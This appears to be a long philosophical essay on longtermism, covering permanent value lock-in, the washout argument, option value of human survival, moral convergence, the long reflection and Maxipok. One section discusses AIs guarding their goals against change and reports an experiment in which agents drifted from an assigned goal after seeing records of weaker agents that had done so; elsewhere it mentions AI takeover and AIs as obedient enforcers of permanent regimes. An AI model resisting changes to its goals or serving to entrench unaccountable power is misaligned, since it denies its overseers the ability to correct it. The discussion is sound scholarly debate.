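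Every past ruler has depended on people who could refuse orders, and internal revolts usually succeed when soldiers and police join in or stand aside. A regime with loyal AIs as its army and police wouldn't face that danger, and ordinary citizens would have little chance against it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such an institution is possible, not that anyone will build one. Perhaps almost nobody would set up a system that they couldn't change later, and perhaps most people would reach similar values after thinking for long enough, so it would matter little who was in charge first. They also allow that lock-in could happen without a tyrant or much effort, because values might settle by themselves in a world of mature technology, immortal people and obedient AIs.

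They do give one reason to expect some lock-in eventually. If the chance of entering a permanent state is at least 0.1% each year, the chance of having entered one is over 99% after 5,000 years. This assumes the yearly chance never falls close to zero. But a society that had permanently made every such state extremely unlikely would already have stabilised something important about itself.

### From ten years of power to ten thousand

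MacAskill thinks such lasting effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Later dictators might not need police if they could design the preferences of new citizens so that they loved the regime.

Free societies could also lock in their values by accident. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses because older scientists die and younger ones have better views. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If so, parents who could choose their children's moral beliefs might stop it. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could remove his or her own ability to doubt, and strong social pressure might lead more moderate people to do something similar.

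Space settlement could make a distribution of power permanent without changing anyone's mind. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first can keep it. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach. Settlement might therefore follow soon after AI transforms industry, and the rules for dividing up space could matter for as long as stars exist.

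A regime doesn't need the technology for permanent rule from the start. A world government that expects to hold power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the first ten would total 10,230 years.

Whether that works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in every period, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods. But if the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting through any number of periods. These figures are invented, but they show that a regime that keeps extending its rule must also make each extension safer than the last. The same process could help a better government. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill describes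 how a short period of careful reflection could lead to longer ones.

He expects all this soon because he expects AGI soon. In August 2025, he cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he gave a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI, would start within ten years. During such an explosion, even a small lead could become overwhelming, and leaders would want strong controls to get through the upheaval safely. They might also expect to live long enough to enjoy the results.

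MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, and that most of this reduction will come from something other than human extinction or AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, and uses this to argue that existential risk should not be the only priority.

History is reasonable evidence that rulers will try to make their values last. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But history is much weaker evidence that rulers will succeed, since nearly every regime that has tried to rule forever has fallen.

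### The claim that everything else washes out

Many people who think about the long term believe that, except for extinction, the effects of anything we do will fade or become impossible to predict. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models someone choosing between a project with near-term benefits and one with long-term benefits. Their evidence gets noisier the further ahead they look, and if it gets noisy fast enough, they should choose the near-term project even when more is at stake in the long term.

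The usual answer is that some states of the world tend to persist once we enter them. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* calls them attractor states and points out that we could enter some of them soon. To influence the far future, we would then only have to predict whether we will enter such a state, not everything that happens afterwards.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nothing we can do now will have a positive influence worth considering a billion years from now. If an action's intended effect has a 50% chance of coming to nothing each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. He then generously assumes that humanity enters a very stable state with good values, and that the effect has only a 1% chance of failing every million years. Its chance of lasting a billion years is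 still only 0.004%.

On that generous assumption, though, the effect has a 99% chance of lasting a million years and a 90% chance of lasting ten million, and would last 100 million years on average. So the calculation is a good reason to ignore the year one billion, but it leaves plenty of time for a lock-in to matter. Schwitzgebel doesn't say exactly where, between a thousand and a billion years, we should stop counting. He also objects to lock-in on other grounds: a system too rigid to change may be unable to cope with problems its founders didn't foresee, and creative descendants are unlikely to stay bound by our values.

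Schwitzgebel's doubts apply to preventing extinction too. He imagines a nuclear war that has a 5% chance of destroying humanity but frightens the survivors into being more careful, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He uses this example to argue that anyone can invent such a story, and that we have no good way to decide which ones to believe.

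MacAskill also thinks that human extinction would make less difference in the long term than it seems, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance of aliens settling our part of space at around 50%. Saving humanity would then mostly determine who lives here. He suggests that if all these civilisations were equally good in expectation, this would reduce the value of preventing extinction by perhaps 75%.

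To keep extinction as a top priority, sceptics would have to predict that human civilisation will be better than its replacements. But if they can predict that, it is hard to see why they couldn't also predict that a democracy with a permanent hold on power would be better than a permanent dictatorship. They could reply that human societies differ less from each other than from alien or AI civilisations, though a dictator who enjoyed torture might be worse than either.

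### Would an AI keep its values?

An AI usually has a reason to protect its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it came to want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, which would be a disaster by its present standards.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reply in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an AI to keep its goals. While an AI wants paperclips, it can take the best means of making them. Once it stops wanting them, it has no reason to make any, so it never fails to pursue the goal it has. This is a fair point about what counts as irrational, but it does little to show that lock-in would fail. Engineers could still build AIs that guard their goals, and keeping a goal is still usually a good way to achieve it.

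The practical doubts are more serious. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik points out that future AI may be a society of interacting systems with no single place to store its goals. Software is also easier to edit than a brain, so without careful protection AI values might change faster than ours. Self-improvement could also corrupt an AI's goals. If each upgrade has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the AI has only about a 37% chance of getting through a million upgrades with its goals intact. It could check each upgrade first, but any mind may find it hard to verify the goals of a cleverer one.

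Experiments on current AI are only loosely relevant to institutions that last millions of years. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents that were told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a simulated stock market. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. Worryingly, they often strayed when given the records of weaker agents that had already done so. An institution that passed its records from one AI to the next might spread errors in the same way, which is a reason to keep restarting from clean copies of the original AI.

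Tomasik leans towards thinking goals will be hard to preserve, and he expects values to change enormously before anyone succeeds. He compares us to a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and concludes the trend will continue forever. It would be surprising if, out of every species and period in Earth's history, the values that became permanent were those of humans in the 21st century.

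### When rivals keep the world changing

Even AIs with perfectly stable goals might not keep the world stable, because AIs with more competitive goals could take over. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' inability to monitor everyone, and that competition between societies is the source most likely to remain.

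Competition could still end if the first country to develop advanced AI became unbeatable, if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements turned out to be easy to defend. Otherwise, competition might itself lead to a predictable future, in which the galaxy is full of beings much like Bostrom's minds that only work and reproduce. Karnofsky describes a third possibility, in which people deliberately keep the future open and diverse. He thinks most of his argument would hold without lock-in, because this could still be the last century in which humans shape what replaces them.

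Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Its historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

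Assadi thinks it is hard to see how we could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong cooperation between rival powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that cooperation then fails, and a 50% chance that defenders then have no strong advantage. The chance that all three are missing is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18%. He doesn't endorse any particular figures, but someone would have to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

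### Is permanence better than extinction?

The table compares three futures with extinction, which counts as zero. In the cruel order, rulers keep most people happy and torment a minority. The mediocre order is decent but achieves little of what is possible. In the drifting future, values never settle. Half its years have 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and the other half have the reverse. All the figures are invented yearly averages.

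| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Value with equal weights | Value if suffering counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel order | 60 | 40 | +20 | −340 |
| Mediocre order | 20 | 1 | +19 | +10 |
| Endless drift | 50 | 50 | 0 | −450 |

A regime that tormented nearly everyone would be worse than extinction on almost any view. The cruel order in the table is harder to judge, because a ruler who can design loyal citizens can also make them happy. On the symmetric total view, it is better than extinction and slightly better than the mediocre order. That changes if suffering counts more than one and a half times as much as happiness. On lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, a single victim below the threshold would make this future worse than nothing. MacAskill argues that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, which is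 a reason to fear more than a small amount of cruelty.

Most people would prefer the mediocre order to extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an attractive version in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, free, peaceful and wonderfully happy, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. By common-sense standards this seems close to the best possible future, but it would contain only a tiny fraction of the people who could live in a galaxy full of digital minds. A total utilitarian would still choose it over extinction, but might give it up for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of filling the galaxy with happy people, which very few others would accept.

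A lexical threshold negative utilitarian would judge even the mediocre order worse than extinction if one life in millions of years fell below the threshold. On less extreme views, it could also be worse than extinction if it treated only humans decently. A permanent version of today's world, with free elections and factory farms, might have negative total value once we counted the animals.

If happiness and suffering count equally, the drifting future is no better or worse than extinction, because its good and bad periods cancel out. Anyone who gives suffering extra weight would prefer extinction. Suppose a coin toss would instead make either the good periods or the bad ones permanent. The expected value is still zero, but with the function r(p) = p² from Buchak's theory, the toss is worth −90 + 0.25 × 180 = −45. A risk-averse person who counts happiness and suffering equally would therefore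 prefer drift, in which no terrible period lasts.

Competition is unlikely to be as neutral as a coin flip, and the traits it favors could make drift much better or much worse. Assadi mentions that, as with the copied accountants, competition could reward workers who enjoy their jobs or workers who are afraid of doing them badly. An evolutionary future could be better than extinction, even for people who never wanted it, if competition favored enjoyment, but far worse if it favored fear.

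A world government could prevent that, but it might also turn into a tyranny that nobody could escape. Caplan, whom Assadi cites, points out that a totalitarian world state could let its science and economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. It would have no richer neighbours to make its officials doubt the system, and stagnation might even help it survive.

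## Should the decision be left to our descendants?

Extinction or an inescapable world state would take the choice about humanity's future away from every later generation. If we avoid both, people who know far more than we do can decide whether to settle space, create digital minds or redesign themselves. This is a reason to want humanity to survive even if we aren't sure its future will be good.

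*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) records an early version of the argument from MacAskill, who notes that Aristotle defended slavery even though he was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics. MacAskill thinks we are probably making equally deep mistakes, so we should keep our options open while we learn more, for example by making sure humanity doesn't die out in the next few centuries. Our descendants can still decide to stay on Earth, or even to let the species end, but nobody can reverse extinction once it has happened.

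### What our descendants would need

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. It is highest when we don't know whether we'll need the option, couldn't easily recover it once lost, and will be able to make a better-informed choice later. Humanity's survival seems to meet the first two conditions. In *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) finds the option value argument for survival weakest on the third, because learning more helps only if people are able and willing to act on what they learn.

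Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider leaving the decision whether to settle space to our descendants. To choose better than we could, they would need better values, a better understanding of what settlement would be like, or more willingness and ability to do what they thought was right. Better understanding seems the most likely of these, since science and forecasting will probably improve. Our descendants could also choose better without sharing all our values. Suppose you care only about happiness, and they care equally about happiness, beauty and knowledge. They might still produce more happiness than you would by deciding now, because they would know much more.

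If settlement looked bad, holding back could be much harder, because our descendants would have to give up enormous wealth and prevent every group from setting out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that our descendants would need to reach a fairly high standard in values, understanding and coordination at the same time, so a little progress might add nothing. For example, knowing that settlement would be a disaster wouldn't help a civilisation that couldn't stop one determined group from launching.

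### Why the worst futures wouldn't use the option

The main objection is that people good enough to prevent a terrible future are unlikely to be heading for one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most future disvalue to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, and those agents would not refrain from causing it for the reasons we would.

In this example with invented figures, wise agents have a 40% chance of controlling the future. They will discover whether expansion is worth +10 or −10, which are equally likely. There is a 60% chance that indifferent agents will take over instead and produce an outcome worth −5. Staying at home and extinction both count as zero.

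| Who is in charge | Probability | Value if everyone expands | Value if wise agents can abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise agents | 40% | 0 | +5 |
| Indifferent agents | 60% | −5 | −5 |
| **Expected value** | | **−3** | **−1** |

The option raises the expected value of survival by two units, but survival is still worse than extinction. The two would be equal if the chance of wise agents rose to 50%. All of the gain comes from the first row, where the agents are trustworthy but the right choice is unclear. So the argument is strongest for someone who trusts future people and is unsure which moral view they will turn out to support. It has no force for someone who mainly worries that nobody altruistic will be in charge.

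Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the value of leaving the decision to our descendants. It was worth 0.07, in arbitrary units, when the value of the future had a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.9. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, descendants who avoided every bad future and kept every good one would add about 0.22, so the option in the model is worth about a third of a perfect one.

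In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from his thesis, Rozendal reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether future people will be both able and motivated to change course. The option has value only if they are both, and a civilisation that is wise, powerful and coordinated will probably have a good future anyway. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a small group of altruists who manage to end a civilisation that is going badly because they have no better way to improve it. But if that were possible, a small group of ambitious people might also be able to end a civilisation that was going very well.

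*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same case about s-risks and concludes that some people should work on preventing the worst outcomes now. One commenter points out that survival also brings "option disvalue", such as the option of losing control. Another doubts that reflection would help even if humans stayed in charge, since many people believe in harsh retribution or would accept terrible suffering for the sake of great happiness. This commenter wouldn't be reassured if AIs that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips first reflected on whether to make them green or blue.

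Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to hold back from expanding is itself very unlikely to be harmful, because wise descendants would be unlikely to hold back in exactly the cases where we would want them to expand. This is compatible with the first comment, since the option can be harmless even if the survival that makes it possible also lets worse agents do as they like.

In an essay that both collections quote, Gloor still gives option value some weight. Even after long reflection, some risks of suffering would be left to reduce, and our descendants may discover considerations that change how we should think about those risks. But he denies that a small credence, such as 1% to 20%, in views that prize happy futures is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

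### Will later values be better?

The chance of wise agents matters a lot in these examples, so it would help to know whether people's values will improve. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They define a "mostly-great" future as one that achieves at least half the value of the best futures we could feasibly reach. They think such futures are a narrow target, so somebody will probably have to aim for one. Some readers of their drafts expected moral agreement to come so naturally that even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching one.

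Nearly everyone today values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and agreement about them may not last once technology can provide whatever people ultimately want. Someone who cares only about pleasure might design a life of uniform bliss. Someone who thinks a good life means satisfying one's preferences might find that life nearly worthless, because a mind in that state would have hardly any preferences to satisfy.

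People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Nobody has reflected for very long, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare us to two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close after ten metres but will be far apart after a hundred miles. Posthumans who could redesign their own minds might diverge much faster.

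The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy and women's rights suggest that moral views have improved. But modern values shaped our own, so we would expect to approve of the direction of change. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might now regard a different set of changes as progress. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, an advantage that would matter little once human labour had no economic value.

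On some moral views, history doesn't show steady progress. A total utilitarian could regard smaller families as a huge loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and farms now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. Past victims of injustice often won better treatment by protesting and organising, but farmed animals can't do that. Digital workers might never complain either, if their designers made them that way.

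Advanced AI could help people reason better, but only if they want its help. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after thousands of years of reflection you would stop giving your partner's interests special importance. You would probably buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people would respond in much the same way to advice from a wiser version of themselves.

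Greater wealth might make people more generous, since one person can enjoy only so many comforts. But so far, billionaires give away little of what their wealth could earn. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some people might also want to own as many galaxies as possible, so no amount of wealth would satisfy them.

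### Moral truth and motivation

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against wide convergence applies whether or not moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, the truth may strike most people as alien. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they have a reason to avoid learning anything that would demand great sacrifices. If it doesn't, they can accept the truth and ignore it, just as many people agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

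If there are no such facts, nothing seems to lead people to the same view. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of countless experiences nobody has ever had is best. Their shared human nature is unlikely to settle these questions.

This is a good reason to doubt that our descendants will agree on the best possible future. It is less worrying for the comparison with extinction, because people can disagree about the best experience and still agree that nobody should be tortured. But factory farming shows that wide agreement that cruelty is wrong doesn't guarantee that people will stop it.

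In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant argues that we should expect a future that is neutral on average if people will redesign themselves and their children and competition will select their beliefs. Moorhouse replies that he and MacAskill left out futures worse than nothing to keep their argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely. Neutrality would be a plausible guess if our successors cared only about things that don't matter to us, but too hopeful if they also needed vast numbers of unhappy workers.

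Someone who expects no convergence might decide to seek power instead of trusting later generations. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. By that person's standards, this might raise the value of the future to a millionth of what it would be if they controlled everything. But if humans, AIs and aliens all tend to converge, the future is already worth much more. If it will achieve 10% of its potential given survival, raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 also adds a millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person could do better than that by working on survival or on the quality of the future, so they recommend acting mainly on the assumption that convergence is broad.

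### Could a minority buy a good future?

Trade might produce a very good future even if only a few people had the right values. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money.

Future groups could divide up space in the same way. Suppose most people want a free and comfortable society in the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians want as many happy minds as possible. If the majority keeps our galaxy and the utilitarians take the others within reach, each group gets nearly everything it wants. People who care about digital workers could also pay employers to treat them well, if good treatment were cheap. Altruists with different values can make deals like this today, but superintelligent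 negotiators could find many more and write contracts that nobody could break.

Groups can sometimes share the same resources too. If one wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they might create people who are both blissful and wise. Sharing is harder when each group wants as much as possible of something very specific. For example, two groups that value worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

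Trade also works less well when many people want unlimited resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in 100 of those whose desire for resources never levels off. People who want to collect galaxies could still heavily outnumber them. If very few people end up with power, there may be no one with good values among them to bargain. A majority could also ban whatever the minority values most.

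Threats to create suffering could make this bargaining disastrous. Even if nobody carries them out, people with good values may lose most of their resources to extortion, because they are less willing to make threats themselves.

If people carry out threats, even a little suffering could outweigh large gains from trade. Suppose bargaining produces 98 units of happiness and threats produce one unit of suffering. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness would value the result at +88, but someone who gives it a hundred times as much weight would value it at −2. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. They are not sure that every group would agree to a legal system that banned threats, or that such a system would last.

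They still consider trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future. In an earlier book, MacAskill guessed that if humanity survives, the future will achieve under 1% of its potential value in expectation. He first raised that estimate to close to 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5% to 10%.

### Ten thousand years of philosophy

If bad decisions could become permanent before values improve, one solution is to postpone them. MacAskill and Ord have proposed a "long reflection", which would begin once humanity had reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing. In one version, ten billion people spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable before anyone settles other stars. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, that would be one part in 100,000 of its lifespan, or about seven hours in an 80-year life.

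AIs could supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but MacAskill wants humans to make the judgements, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a very clever AI to work out what is right and then do it. People might also decide that some disagreements can't be resolved, and so divide space between different ways of life.

The proposal would postpone much of transhumanism. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* stresses that supporters of the long reflection want to hold off on transhumanist enhancement. In *The Precipice*, Ord lists genetic improvement of human biology among the bold changes that people should think about before making. A strict pause would therefore delay Pearce's plan to remove suffering from the genome, and people and animals would go on suffering in the meantime.

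In his 2021 post *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that ordinary social change is often practically irreversible, because millions of small choices add up within decades. He argues that stopping this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than anything needed to prevent nuclear war. After a few generations, people might come to see a static world of discussion as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, creating the kind of lock-in that the long reflection was supposed to prevent.

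Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, adds that humanity might have to make momentous and irreversible decisions just to become safe enough to begin the long reflection. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry suggests that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict so often that it may not make sense to treat them as separate stages.

Ord anticipates some of this and prefers the bare minimum of binding international rules to a single world state. Hanson also accepts that people might slow down change in a few areas for a limited time. A temporary ban on launching interstellar spacecraft would interfere with daily life much less than a ban on all lasting change, and a fixed end date would make it harder for a minority to prolong the ban. But even this ban would have to stop everyone capable of a launch, since a single settlement could spread out of reach.

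### A place to stop on the way

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a viatopia as a temporary stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A society might seek wealth, knowledge, peace and low catastrophic risk, which would be useful for almost any future it later chose. It would also encourage people to reflect on their values and keep many kinds of future possible.

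The long reflection is one possible viatopia, though with superintelligent help it might not take long. MacAskill contrasts his approach with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives us no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

In the EA Forum comments on MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. MacAskill's list partly answers this, since it is easier to see that peace is useful than to say what the perfect society would do with it. Wei Dai's objection is harder to answer. MacAskill wants better arguments to win over time, but people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and Dai thinks most people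 lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. Dai suspects that we need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everybody accepts it.

Another commenter suggested that well-regulated markets might be enough. Ord replied that a perfectly efficient market can produce a wonderful life for one person and misery for eight billion, so the outcome would depend heavily on how governments redistributed wealth. Trade between value systems has the same limitation, because a group with nothing to offer has to hope that others will bargain for it.

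MacAskill's precise definition of a viatopia also allows a lot of volatility, because it only requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best outcome is worth +100, a society with an 80% chance of reaching it and a 20% chance of a future worth −100 has an expected value of +60, which is above the threshold of +50. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness might value the same gamble at −120. For people who reject this kind of arithmetic, MacAskill offers another definition, which requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. People who worry mainly about suffering would have good reason to insist on the second condition.

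## Is it better to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive?

To reach a very good future, humanity has to survive and build a society worth surviving into. People with limited time and money have to decide which to work on. Bostrom advises them to concentrate on avoiding disaster. His rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any future without an existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish between an acceptable future and a superb one.

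That would be sensible if nearly every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless, because the only way to help would be to make the worthless ones less likely. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against both the assumption and the rule. The paper finds three serious arguments for Dichotomy, though it may look implausible from the start because a permanent dictator could presumably make the future anything from wonderful to terrible.

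### Three reasons to think the future is all-or-nothing

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time, much as a planet captures some passing objects while others escape. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might be drawn towards 90%, while anything worse drifts towards zero.

Economics offers one reason to expect this. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goals. The first term levels off, because a thousandth house adds little enjoyment, while the second keeps rising steadily. Someone who gets little satisfaction from moral spending might keep their first million dollars for themselves, but if they had a trillion, they would give away 99.9999% of it. In a rich enough future, even people with weak moral motives would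 spend nearly everything on moral goals.

The argument fails for people who want to collect galaxies. MacAskill and Assadi add that one person's wish to be the richest in the world can be satisfied, but if many people have that wish, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. And people who do spend their fortunes on moral goals may have the wrong goals, such as building endless temples to their god.

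The second argument is that there may be a limit on how good a future can be. If a happy, peaceful solar system is already near that limit, most futures without a catastrophe will be nearly as good as possible. For this to work, the limit must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already, or there would be little to gain from the long-term future. If the limit applies to the universe's total value, the importance of helping someone today also depends on how well people lived in ancient societies, or how well aliens live now.

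Suffering causes a worse problem. Suppose the solar system will fill with beings in agony unless we take a gamble that will either end civilisation painlessly or make this hell ten times as large. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, we should gamble only if its probability is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find that threshold fairly plausible, which suggests that badness has no limit even if goodness does. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach, so if one good solar system is already near the limit of goodness, the worst possible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as any future can be good. Even a one in 10^22 chance of that future would then make survival bad in expectation, and a view meant to show that survival is what matters would favour extinction.

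Rejecting the ceiling is also uncomfortable, because it can mean giving up a guaranteed utopia for a small chance of a much larger one. In the EA Forum symposium that Tremlett organised, MacAskill thought this trade was problematic even for a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size, but he also found the alternative views really problematic and called the subject "a mess".

The third argument is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than any other. If "valorium", meaning whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources, is over a thousand times better than what people would otherwise produce, a future without it is close to worthless by comparison. The fact that nearly all ways of arranging matter have no value doesn't by itself show that people will fail to produce valorium, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements of matter, as they do when they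 build cars.

The evidence about valorium is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. We can also imagine choosing between ten years as good as the best moments of our lives and three days of the best experience possible, followed by a neutral life for the rest of the ten years. Each of the three days would have to be about 1,200 times as good as a day in the first option for the two to be equally good. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that the three days would be that good, but they allow that this may be a failure of imagination and remain agnostic about valorium.

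Their more general objection is that different groups may divide up space. If a group that makes valorium controls 30% of the stars, the future gets about 30% of its possible value, and anything that raises the group's share to 31% improves the future without preventing a catastrophe. This objection is strongest if there are few groups. If millions of groups with independent values each took a little territory, the differences might average out and leave nearly every surviving future about equally good. But the average would still depend on which values were common when space was divided, and people could try to influence that.

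Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives equal credence to an all-or-nothing future and to a smooth range of futures should expect a good chance of something in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi object to the argument that we should act as if valorium exists because far more is at stake if it does. They answer that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If we favour a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest, we should favour even more strongly one on which it is ten billion times better.

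### A safer world that is worth less

If futures aren't all-or-nothing, an action can do good in two ways. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which somebody simply wastes the time or money. The action's gain is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok is based only on the first term.

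MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everybody. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse at every later time. If the future without the government has a value of 1, the gain is

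(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

The government would make the world safer, but the future would lose about 4% of its value. Under Maxipok, we should still choose the government. It would be worth having only if it made the future less than 1% worse.

The result also depends on the harm being permanent. If civilisation lasted a million years and the authoritarian control faded after a thousand, the average loss would be only 0.005%, and the government would clearly be worth it.

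The formula gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero. That suits extinction by bioweapon, at least if we ignore whatever might replace us, but a permanent regime of torture would be far worse than zero. If C is the value of a catastrophe, the complete formula is

(Px − Pb)(Kb − Cb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Cx − Cb).

Suppose the world government would remove a 1% risk of a tyranny worth −10 instead of a 1% risk of extinction. A good future worth 1 is 11 better than that tyranny, so after subtracting the 0.05 lost in freedom or diversity, the expected gain would be 0.01 × 11 − 0.05 = +0.06, and we should accept the world government. It would break even if the tyranny were worth −4. It makes sense to give up more freedom or diversity to avoid a worse catastrophe.

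The last term, which the simpler formula lacks, measures the value of making a catastrophe less bad without making it less likely. If there is a 10% chance of a tyranny worth −4, and someone finds a way to make it worth −2, the gain is 0.2. That is five times as large as the loss from the world government in the original example, but it counts as zero in the simpler formula. The longer formula is better for anyone who mainly worries about suffering.

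### A principle or a rule of thumb?

One reader complained that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked an unusually strong version of Maxipok, which Bostrom may not have held, though some of his writing seems to support it. As Tremlett noted when announcing the forum's debate, Bostrom had called Maxipok "a rule of thumb, a prima facie suggestion". MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter claim about the decisions that matter most for the long term. It says that any action that is near-best overall (for example, 90% of the maximum) must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk (for example, 88% of the maximum). A single counterexample can refute that claim without showing that Maxipok is a bad rule of thumb. To replace it, critics need a rule that gives better advice more often.

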